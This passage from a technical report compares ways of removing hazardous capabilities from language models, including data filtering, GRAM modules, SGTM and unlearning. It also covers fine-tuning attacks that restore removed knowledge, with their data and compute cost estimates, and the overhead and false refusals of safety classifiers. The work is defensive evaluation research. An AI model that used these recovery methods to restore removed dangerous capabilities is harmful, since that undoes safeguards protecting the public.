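To measure elicited forget performance, Roland and colleagues use the same fine-tuning sample for every method, 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each removed domain. This is about 0.5 million tokens per domain, or 1.3% of the 40 million that the baseline trained on. Fine-tuning can make up to 200 passes over the sample but stops when the loss on held-out text no longer improves, and the tester keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The test therefore allows little data but a fairly large amount of computation, since 200 passes add up to about 105 million tokens of training. Roland and colleagues intend it to represent an attacker with limited means, and they expect that an attacker with much more data or compute could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

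The test on Simple Stories is smaller, with 128 sequences from each removed topic and 75 training steps. The table shows the compute ratios on removed topics before and after this training.

| Method | Forget | Elicited forget | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| FT-Full | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

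The filtered models had no knowledge of the removed topics to recover, but their scores still rose by 0.09 because they learned from the sample. A rise alone therefore doesn't prove that a method only suppressed knowledge. The same sample brought MaxEnt to 0.98, well above the filtered models and within the margin of error of the baseline, which is evidence that MaxEnt suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. GRAM ended at about the same level as the filtered models.

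FT-Full and FT-LoRA probably start and finish with lower scores than filtering because they are weaker on stories in general. Their core scores on this test bed are only 0.87 and 0.84, against 0.96 for filtering. Starting and finishing lower therefore doesn't mean that they removed the topics more thoroughly.

The result for MaxEnt was the same in the 800-million-parameter models. Its forget score on the dual-use domains was low, and fine-tuning reversed most of that effect, while GRAM and FT-LoRA stayed close to filtering.

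A fixed sample of half a million tokens makes it harder to compare models of different sizes, because Roland and colleagues train larger models on more data. The sample is about a fifth of the text in each removed domain for their 50-million-parameter model, but only 1.3% for their 800-million-parameter model. They acknowledge that if elicited forget scores fall with model size, this is partly because the test becomes weaker relative to the training.

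### How much training brings biology back

Shilov and colleagues turn the test around. They fix how much the model must recover and count how much training that takes.

The researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to remove. Wikipedia's classifier scores articles on 64 topics, and the researchers assigned each article to its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. SGTM reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP hidden units in each layer for biology articles. The researchers treated a random 10% of the other articles as confidently labelled and left the rest unlabelled.

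The comparison methods were a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on related subjects. All the runs had the same number of training steps, and the researchers repeated each three times.

The classifier's labels contain realistic errors. An article about a disease or a pesticide can explain a good deal of biology without counting as a biology article, and the weak filter leaves it in. SGTM also trains on such articles, yet its biology loss was higher than with either filter, both at the end of training and at any given loss on other subjects. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled biology text mostly updating the reserved parameters, a tendency they measured directly in their bilingual models.

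SGTM's drawback was the 5% compute penalty on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also give it as 6% without explaining the difference, which may come from rounding. If the baseline could match SGTM with 5.3% less compute, SGTM would need 1/0.947 = 1.056 times as much compute as the baseline, or 5.6% more. Rounding would turn 5.3% into 5% and 5.6% into 6%.

The relearning test consisted of fine-tuning all of each model's parameters on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. For comparison, the test included a copy of that unfiltered model that was treated with RMU and then fine-tuned in the same way.

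| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The corpus contains roughly 137 million tokens of biology. To recover the removed capability, the SGTM and strict-filter models needed the equivalent of two thirds of that, so they had retained little biology knowledge, while the RMU model needed about a tenth.

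SGTM's model was slightly worse than the filtered models on general knowledge, which alone might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, taken after 8,500 steps for the weak filter and 8,000 for the strict one, when their general loss equalled SGTM's final loss. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weak filter. Its biology loss also fell faster than the weak filter's at the beginning, which Shilov and colleagues take as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. SGTM's advantage over RMU is far too large for its weaker general performance to explain, but the experiment gives no good reason to think that SGTM's removal lasts longer than filtering's.

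### Filtering against a larger budget

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the durability of filtering on a much larger language model, with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a classifier to find hazardous biology in the pretraining data. According to Shilov and colleagues, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, so filtering removed over 8% of the training data. The filtered model did worse on dual-use questions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, to restore the lost performance. By contrast, a few hundred steps can be enough to undo refusal training or unlearning.

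That is a large improvement, but the attack is still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate from O'Brien and colleagues' published running times that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single H200, a data-centre processor, and costs about $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Acquiring the text and skill may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

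O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. Every method that removes stored knowledge has this limitation. A model trained without virology papers can still read English and knows general biology, so it may be able to answer a question using a paper that a user pastes in or a search tool retrieves. Fine-tuning tests don't measure this, so a developer whose product includes web search should also test the model on the removed domain with reference material available. If the score rises sharply, the product needs controls on what the model can retrieve.

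Maiwald and colleagues tested protein language models, whose developers usually publish the weights. These models are trained to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence, and what they learn can help predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained models with the ESM-2 architecture from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Each model was trained on about 315 billion tokens.

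In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 on average, while at every size it changed the loss on non-viral proteins little, by at most 0.008. But when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld proteins, for up to 5,000 steps or 1.3 billion tokens, the models regained nearly all of the lost performance. To match an unfiltered model of the same size in loss on viral proteins, the 150-million-parameter model needed 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), the 650-million-parameter model 4.1 to 4.6, and the 3-billion-parameter model 14 to 24. These are ranges because the researchers scored the models only at intervals. Even the highest figure would cost less than $80 in rented processor time. The larger models learned faster per step, but filtering had also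 put them further behind.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable, whereas Roland and colleagues find that filtering and GRAM resist fine-tuning. These conclusions are compatible because the amounts of fine-tuning data were so different. The protein models could train on up to 1.3 billion tokens of withheld data, and the language models on half a million tokens per domain. Filtering forces an attacker to teach the model the subject again, which is a real barrier with a few hundred documents but much less of one with the whole withheld dataset.

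For proteins, most of that dataset is public. Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding and preparing data from their estimate, and note that this cost could matter more for other kinds of model. They also trained only one model per combination of size and filter, and used fewer training steps than the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run would probably have left the filtered models further behind.

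### Separating recovery from new learning

Fine-tuning on virology papers teaches any model virology, so a test has to separate what the model recovers from what it newly learns. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a way to do this, which Xiao and colleagues use. They split the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible and apply unlearning to both. They then fine-tune the model on one part, which contains 80% of the questions, and score it on the other 20%.

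One dataset consists of twentieth-century events and their dates. Learning when one event happened is little help in dating an unrelated one, so if fine-tuning on some of the dates restores the others, the model must have retained them. By this test, RMU mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. It lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and fine-tuning on other questions raised it back to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the loss.

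A broad domain is harder to divide in this way, since a paper on one virus teaches vocabulary and methods that help with papers on other viruses. The tester then needs a reference model that never trained on the domain. The GRAM and SGTM experiments use filtered models for this purpose. If a controlled model does better in the domain than the reference after identical fine-tuning, that is evidence that it already had some of the knowledge. This test is expensive because the reference needs its own pretraining run. A developer who can't afford one at full size could train two smaller models, one with the domain and one without, but the result might not hold for the large model.

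The unfiltered baseline should be fine-tuned too, as one of Maiwald and colleagues' experiments shows. They fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two narrowed only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by about a fifth. Most of the 63% was therefore an improvement that any such model would have had.

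### The choice of fine-tuning text

Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of unlearning methods can depend on which data the tester trains the model on. They used TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of invented people, which makes it easy to produce a reference model that has never seen the facts. The table gives some of their results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The score is extraction strength, which measures how much of the forgotten text the model can reproduce, so lower is better. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an unlearning method that treats the forget text as answers to avoid.

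| Model | Before fine-tuning | After retain text | After forget text | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

RMU appears much more durable than gradient ascent and nearly as durable as NPO when testers fine-tune only on retain text, but it is by far the least durable of the three when they also fine-tune on forget text.

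Chen and colleagues partly explain this by how gradients work. The update to a weight is proportional to the activation that enters it, so fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text activates its input. Retain text may hardly activate the inputs that the forgotten facts depend on, in which case edits to those weights survive. Forget text activates those inputs again. This explains why retain text alone is a weak test, but not why forget text alone raised RMU's score only to 0.139. Until someone can explain that, the safest course is to try several mixtures and judge each method by its worst result.

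The reference model's score also shows that the fine-tuning budget was reasonable. It never rose above 0.085, so the fine-tuning was too light to teach the facts to a model that lacked them. RMU's score of 0.755 shows that the fine-tuning was heavy enough to bring back facts that a model still had. Every elicitation test needs both checks. If a model known to have a suppressed capability doesn't recover it, the test is too weak. If the never-trained model reaches the baseline's score, the final score no longer distinguishes removal from suppression, but the tester can still compare how long each model took, as Shilov and colleagues do.

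### Low recovery in a model with nothing to recover

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) shows that a small rise in accuracy after fine-tuning can come from an unlearning method that worked, one that did nothing or one that ruined the model. Ataee and Triantafillou applied the same relearning test to versions of Llama-3.1-8B produced by 11 unlearning methods, and measured how much accuracy each version regained on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

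| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| Clear change, with the model still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| General collapse | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.000 to 0.012 |

A developer who looked only at the last column would choose a method that either left the hazardous knowledge intact or destroyed everything else along with it.

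TRIAGE distinguishes these cases by how much unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to its own weights. For a collection of texts C and a weight θᵢ, the sensitivity is the average squared gradient of the loss L,

Fᵢ(C) = average over the texts x in C of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)².

Ataee and Triantafillou compute this before and after unlearning for three kinds of text: the forget text, text on neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and general text. They express the overall change as a percentage of the original. The methods that did almost nothing changed every figure by less than 1%. The methods that caused a collapse changed the general-text figure by 11% to 15%. RMU changed the figure by 7.1% on forget text, 6.0% on neighbouring text and 0.2% on general text.

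Only RMU changed the model more on the forget text than on both other kinds of text, yet the model still regained 0.27 in accuracy, the second-largest recovery. An edit aimed at the right knowledge can therefore still be easy to undo. Across the 11 models, those with larger changes on forget text tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65). If larger changes meant more thorough removal, these models should have recovered less. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that their measure detects change but can't establish that knowledge is gone.

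A developer who only needs a pass or fail result can usually do without the gradients. Accuracy on the forget questions before the relearning test shows whether the method did anything, and accuracy on general questions shows whether the model collapsed. Partial damage is easier to miss. In Chen and colleagues' TOFU experiment, gradient ascent lowered the model's general usefulness score to 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the reference. Fine-tuning on retain text brought the score back up to 0.67 but also nearly tripled the extraction score. Some of the apparent forgetting was probably general damage that the fine-tuning repaired.

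The fine-tuning can also harm the model's general performance, and an attacker who wants a capable assistant gains little from a model that can only do virology. The tester should therefore measure general performance again after fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring viral performance in the 650-million-parameter model raised its loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. Shilov and colleagues reduce the risk of such harm by using general text for half of the fine-tuning data.

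Since elicitation tests take time and may miss the best attack, Chen and colleagues also tried to predict their outcome from the weights alone. Their predictor, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), is high when unlearning mostly changed weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text:

FRAG = cos(importance for forget text, squared change) − cos(importance for retain text, squared change).

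Here cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how well two patterns across the weights match, regardless of their size. Over 30 unlearned models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount recovered, compared with −0.36 for the plain distance the weights had moved. But it mainly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that adjust all of them a little, and Chen and colleagues admit it ranks the second kind only coarsely. A developer could use it to decide which candidates to attack first, but would still need to run the attacks.

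### Equal starting points and stated budgets

Many papers rank methods by the rise from the forget score to the elicited score, which favours methods that removed less to begin with. In Xiao and colleagues' results on cybersecurity questions, one variant of RMU rose 11.6 points, from 31.7% to 43.3%, and a variant of another method, MLP Breaking, rose 17.0 points, from 20.2% to 37.2%. The RMU variant ranks higher because its rise is smaller, yet attacking it would give an attacker the more knowledgeable model. The two variants were almost equal in general knowledge, so that doesn't explain the difference.

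Counting the training needed for recovery has the opposite bias. A model that starts with a lower forget score can take longer to recover even if its knowledge returns at the same rate. The fairest comparison is to adjust each method's settings until the forget scores are equal, check that the core scores are close, and then start fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues apply the same logic to general loss by using earlier checkpoints. If the scores can't be matched, a curve of the forget score against the amount of fine-tuning is more informative than either the score's rise or the training needed for recovery.

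A claim that a removal is "robust to fine-tuning" means little without the fine-tuning budget. A report should state how many distinct tokens the tester used, how closely they resembled the removed data, how many passes the fine-tuning made, which parameters it could change, and how often the tester measured the score. It should also say whether the tester tuned the learning rate for each method, because a badly chosen rate can make any removal look permanent, and a rate that suits an unlearned model may not suit GRAM with its modules deleted.

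## Counting the costs of training, memory, serving and engineering

Filtering and GRAM are about equally robust to a small amount of fine-tuning, so a developer choosing between them will mostly compare costs. The four costs to compare separately are training compute, stored parameters, active parameters and engineering effort. Comparisons tend to leave out engineering effort because it has no natural unit.

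### Five profiles and sixteen

The baseline in the dual-use experiment has about 800 million parameters, and each GRAM module adds 640 hidden units to each of 24 layers. A hidden unit has 1,600 incoming weights and 1,600 outgoing ones, so a module has

24 × 640 × 2 × 1,600 ≈ 49.2 million parameters.

A developer who serves the five profiles with filtering trains five models and stores 5 × 800 million = 4.0 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues get the same five profiles from one GRAM run, which stores 800 + 4 × 49.2 = 997 million parameters. The public's version uses 800 million parameters for each token. The vaccine laboratory's version uses 849 million, 6% more than the public's, and a customer with all four capabilities would use the full 997 million, 25% more than the public's.

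The gap widens if the developer wants all sixteen profiles. The GRAM and FT-LoRA figures for that case assume that the modules or adapters work properly when combined.

| Method | Training, 5 profiles | Stored, 5 profiles | Training, 16 profiles | Stored, 16 profiles | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 runs | 4.0B | 16 runs | 12.8B | 800M |
| MaxEnt | 1 run, then 5 rounds of unlearning | 4.0B | 1 run, then 15 rounds | 12.8B | 800M |
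| FT-Full | 1 run | 4.0B | about 1.35 runs | 12.8B | 800M |
| FT-LoRA | 1 run | 1.0B | 1 run | 1.0B | 800M to 997M |
| GRAM | 1 run | 1.0B | 1 run | 1.0B | 800M to 997M |

The 1.35 figure for FT-Full is an extrapolation. Each branch trains on 40 million tokens from its domain and 160 million tokens of core text, so four branches use 800 million tokens, about 5% of the run. With sixteen profiles, each of the four domains appears in eight, which makes 32 rounds of training on 200 million tokens each. The total is 6.4 billion tokens, or about 40% of a run.

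With filtering, training and memory both grow with the number of profiles. With GRAM, memory grows with the number of capabilities the developer can switch on or off, and computation per token grows with the number of those capabilities a customer has. A fifth domain would double the possible profiles to 32, so filtering would need 16 more training runs, while GRAM would need another 49 million parameters.

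GRAM's favourable numbers hold only if the fifth module is there from the start. A developer who decides after training that they need to be able to switch off chemistry too must pretrain again. With FT-LoRA, the developer can add an adapter later. At the settings Roland and colleagues use for most domains, this takes 40 million tokens of domain text and 40 million of core text, about 0.5% of a run. It only works for a domain that the base model never trained on, because an adapter can't remove a capability from the base model.

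Inactive modules also add to the parameter count. In the Simple Stories experiment with 20 removable topics, the modules together hold about 32 million parameters, more than the 26-million-parameter baseline, though only one is active at a time. That is still far fewer parameters than 21 filtered models would hold. Modules also take up a larger share of larger models. Roland and colleagues set each one at about a tenth of the MLP's width, which is 1.2% of all parameters in their 50-million-parameter model but 7% in their 5-billion-parameter model, mainly because token embeddings make up a smaller share of a large model.

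### Matching the compute

Roland and colleagues define the problem as producing every profile within the compute of a single baseline run. The five filtered models in the comparison exceed that limit because each gets a full run, so they show what quality is possible with five times the compute. Within the limit, each would get a fifth of the training, and at the same model size its core score would be about 0.2.

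GRAM and FT-LoRA do have to meet the condition. Because a module or adapter adds active parameters, the researchers shorten the training slightly to compensate. They approximate the compute as tokens times active parameters and multiply the length of training by

λ = baseline FLOPs / routed FLOPs = (L × P) / (L_core × P_core + L_mod × (P_core + P_mod)).

L and P are the baseline's numbers of training tokens and parameters. L_core is the number of tokens that pass through the core alone, and L_mod is the number that pass through the core and one module.

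In the 800-million-parameter run, the training program samples Lisp text at four times its share of the data and text from the other domains at three times theirs. Together these domains supply 520 million of about 16.2 billion tokens, or 3.2%. Each of their tokens takes 6.15% more compute than a core token, so the routed run takes 0.2% more compute than the baseline and λ is 0.998.

As written, the formula treats all core text as passing through the core alone, but in this experiment a fifth of GRAM's core batches also run a randomly chosen module. If those batches count at their real size, 22.6% of all tokens use the extra 6.15% of compute, so the run uses 1.4% more compute than the baseline and λ should be 0.986. GRAM therefore gets about 1.2% more compute than the correction intends, unless the training code counts these batches even though the formula doesn't. FT-LoRA doesn't have this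 problem, because its core batches from the fine-tuning phase already count as adapter batches.

This makes little difference to the results. The compute ratio is a fraction of the baseline's training, so 1.2% more training adds about 0.01 to the core score. There is also a small error in the other direction, because the core stays frozen on half of the special-domain batches. This avoids computing gradients for its weights, which saves perhaps 0.5% of the run. Simple Stories isn't affected by the extra training, because the core plus one module is no larger than the baseline.

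### Idle copies and shared base models

Stored parameters take up more than disk space, because a model has to be loaded into a processor's fast memory before it can answer requests. Suppose one server holds one model and can handle 100 requests a second. The public sends 890 requests a second, and each of four specialist customers sends one. With five separate models, the developer needs nine servers for the public and one for each specialist. That makes thirteen servers, four of which are only 1% busy. If all the profiles share a base model, nine servers can handle all the requests. Separate models waste even more capacity than this example shows, since each also needs a spare server in case one fails.

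A busy server is efficient because it batches requests. The processor has to fetch every active weight from memory to produce one token, but if it works on a hundred requests at once, a single fetch serves all of them. The laboratory's private copy rarely has that many requests to combine, so it runs less efficiently.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey of LoRA methods, gives the memory for N adapters on a shared base as

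N × (size of one adapter) + (size of the base),

compared with N full models. The shared base also makes it possible to batch requests from customers with different adapters. The server multiplies the whole batch by the base weights once and then adds each customer's own small correction.

This does mean giving up a convenience of LoRA. A developer can merge an adapter into the base weights in advance, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original. But the public can't use a base with virology merged into it, so avoiding the extra computation per token means keeping a separate copy of the model in memory. GRAM's modules can't be merged this way because they remain additional hidden units.

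*S-LoRA* (2023) serves thousands of adapters from one machine, using a shared memory pool and custom GPU code that batches requests for different adapters. Unused adapters can stay in the server's ordinary memory, so keeping a rarely used profile available takes few resources. Capability adapters may be larger than usual, however. At 49 million parameters each and two bytes per parameter, a thousand of them would take 98 gigabytes, but memory isn't a problem with four domains, or even forty.

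The same approach should suit GRAM, because every request uses the core and only some need a module. But the withheld capability then sits on the same machine that serves the public, so a software error could switch it on for the wrong customer. A developer concerned about this can run the public version on separate servers with the modules deleted. Public traffic is large enough to keep those servers busy.

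### Classifiers and their charge on every query

A developer can avoid retraining and extra copies by leaving the model unchanged and screening its traffic with a classifier. Each query then requires extra computation, and the classifier blocks some harmless requests.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimate that their two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, add 23.7% to the model's own computation. They trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers made the estimate by applying costs per token to a random sample of real queries and assuming an efficient implementation.

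Refusals also rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. These figures are for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The most thoroughly tested version was a separate prototype, which people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break and which refused about 44% of traffic.

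The successors use much less compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reporting compute relative to their implementation of the previous generation.

| System | Relative compute | Production requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that follows the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
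| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

A probe is a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier, and blocking then depends on the two scores combined.

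Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for this last system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which agrees with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The same post reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table shows a drop of only about a third, because the previous generation refused 0.073% of requests when the researchers measured it alongside the new system. Two of the intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

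An average over all traffic is a poor measure of the effect on the vaccine laboratory, because classifiers block exactly the kind of requests it sends. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and diverted to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), several weeks of rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier cut these diversions by about 85% by August. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

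Independent tests can also show the effect of safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by its safeguards. On a test of agents' work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it, for a combined 22.0%. If the combined figure is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

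Customers also do some of the engineering. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that software using the model must request the fallback to Opus 4.8 in every call, including retries and calls by sub-agents. Otherwise, a blocked request fails. At the launch in June, customers paid nothing for the input of a request blocked before any output. By September, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* listed biology among the categories where customers are charged for such requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Biologists are therefore also charged when the classifier blocks a harmless question.

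### When an extra training run pays for itself

Suppose a developer has a full model for vetted customers and must choose between two ways of serving everyone else. One is to screen the full model's traffic with a classifier. The other is to train a second, filtered model of the same size. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the public model will process in its lifetime. Training takes about 6ND operations, two per parameter and token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Serving takes about 2NT, and a classifier that adds a fraction c costs c × 2NT. The two options cost the same when

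T = 3D / c.

The break-even point, as a multiple of the training tokens, doesn't depend on the model's size. At the 23.7% overhead of the 2025 classifiers, the classifiers have used as much compute as the extra training run once the public model has processed about 13 times as many tokens as it trained on. At 1% overhead, it takes 300 times as many. For the 800-million-parameter model, which trained on 16.2 billion tokens, the break-even point is about 205 billion tokens at 23.7% and 4.9 trillion at 1%.

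If a large commercial model trains on 20 trillion tokens and handles 10 trillion tokens of public traffic a day, the extra run would break even after 25 days against the older classifiers and after 600 days against the newer ones, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. The running cost of classifiers was therefore a reasonable argument for filtering in early 2025, but it is a weak one now.

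The calculation assumes that an operation costs the same in training and in serving. Serving usually uses processors less efficiently, and if it costs twice as much per operation, the break-even point comes in half the time. The calculation also leaves out the memory for a second model, which favours the classifier, and wrongly refused requests, which favour filtering. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, wrong refusals cost as much as a 1% compute overhead if each one costs the developer as much as serving 20 ordinary requests, which is plausible for a business customer who might leave.

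A method that lengthens one run by a fraction q, instead of adding a whole run, breaks even after 3qD/c served tokens. For example, making up for SGTM's slowdown of about 5% would break even against a 1% classifier after the model has served 15 times as many tokens as it was trained on, or after 30 days on the assumptions above. This is much sooner than filtering would break even. These figures don't account for how well each option protects.

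### Engineering effort and the gradient problem

A problem that Roland and colleagues ran into shows how much engineering GRAM can take.

Processors usually can't hold a full training batch at once. In the 800-million-parameter run, eight processors each handle 12 sequences at a time, for seven rounds. The optimiser then adjusts the weights using the summed gradients of all 672 sequences. This is called gradient accumulation, and each round is a micro-batch. In ordinary training the order of micro-batches doesn't matter because every micro-batch updates every weight. In GRAM, a core micro-batch may be meant to update only the core, and the next only the virology module. Training software adds all gradients for a weight into one running total, and they can't be separated afterwards.

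The simplest solution is to give every micro-batch in an update the same kind of text and the same routing. This avoids adding together gradients from different routings, but the model then trains on virology in occasional blocks instead of a little at a time. It is better to mix the texts and, for each micro-batch, freeze the parts of the network that it shouldn't update. The program runs those parts on a detached copy of their weights, which leaves the output unchanged and lets gradients pass through to earlier layers without reaching the frozen weights.

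Roland and colleagues compared the two procedures at 200 million parameters, scoring everything against a baseline trained on mixed batches.

| Model | Core, uniform → mixed | Retain, uniform → mixed | Forget, uniform → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 1.00 | not applicable |
| GRAM | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 1.11 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

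GRAM's retain score rose from well below the baseline's to above it, while its forget score barely changed. A team that used the simple implementation of GRAM would have concluded that the method produced a poor virology model, when the problem was in the training loop.

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's larger gain to stronger, undiluted updates to its modules, and they suspect that the core batches that also run a module contribute. But the ordinary baseline, which has no modules, gained 0.24 from the same change. Mixing the texts within each update may therefore account for up to two thirds of GRAM's gain of 0.36. Separate gradients make this mixing safe for GRAM. Each entry in the comparison had only one training run, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

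Most of the GRAM models in the scaling experiments used uniform batches, which weakened their modules. The researchers compensated by showing the modules special-domain text three or four times as often. They now believe the normal frequency would be enough with mixed batches. They kept the higher frequency when they switched to mixed batches for the 5-billion-parameter model, and its retain score came out higher than they had intended. Uniform batches do more harm as the number of micro-batches per update grows, and the largest models use the most, so a team could miss the problem in small trials and discover it in the expensive run.

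The "one run" count leaves out trial runs. To choose learning rates and batch sizes, Roland and colleagues did 144 runs, training baseline models of four sizes with 12 combinations of settings and three seeds each. If each run used the full data for its model size, the search took about 12 times as much compute as training the 800-million-parameter baseline, or about a third as much as training the 5-billion-parameter one. Every method benefits from this search, so it doesn't favour any of them. MaxEnt needs a further search for each profile, because the best learning rate and retain weight depend on what the model has to forget. GRAM also needs a search over its routing settings, but only once for all the profiles.

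## What each setting of a method trades away

Every score so far is for a method with its settings at particular values. A developer who changes a setting gets a different model, usually better on one objective and worse on another. Some settings can't improve the objective the developer cares about, and some values give bad results on every objective.

### How much special text may update the core

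GRAM's auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch of special-domain text updates the core as well as the module for that domain. Roland and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 on Simple Stories, with three runs at each value. The row for 0.3 gives the scores of their main run.

| Auxiliary spread | Core | Retain | Forget | Elicited forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
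| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

All four scores rise together. When alien stories update the core, the core gets more training on stories in general, and the alien module can build on what the core has learned about aliens. But that knowledge stays in the core when the developer switches the module off. At a spread of 1, a little fine-tuning brings the score on the removed topics back to 0.97, almost the same as MaxEnt, so most of the benefit of separate modules is lost.

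At 0, the forget score is lower than filtering's, but as with FT-Full and FT-LoRA, this is probably because the core is weaker on stories in general. Up to 0.3, the retain and forget scores rise by about the same amount. The tradeoff is worse from 0.3 to 1, where retain rises by 0.09 and forget by 0.12.

Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5, and used 0.5 for the dual-use domains. Those domains make up only 1% of the training text, compared with four of the 48 topics in Simple Stories, so letting the dual-use text update the core probably helps general performance less.

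### Core text with a module switched on

GRAM's other routing setting, core robustness, is the probability that a batch of core text also runs and updates one randomly chosen module. At 0, the modules never train on core text, but a module that is switched on still adds its output when the model processes such text. The public's version, with every module off, then has a core score of 0.98. Switching on any one module lowers the score to 0.87, so a vaccine laboratory using the virology module would have a worse model for everything else.

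Both versions score about 0.93 when the setting is between 0.4 and 0.8. At 1, core text never passes through the core alone during training, so the core comes to depend on having some module on, and the score of the public's version drops to 0.79.

Raising core robustness from 0 to 1 also lowers retain from 1.05 to 0.92, since the modules specialise less. Forget improves from 0.77 to 0.71 and elicited forget from 0.90 to 0.83. Forget was still 0.77 in the main run, which set core robustness to 0.5, so its improvement seems to come in the upper half of the range. At the top of that range the core fails without its modules, so some of the improvement is probably general weakness rather than better removal.

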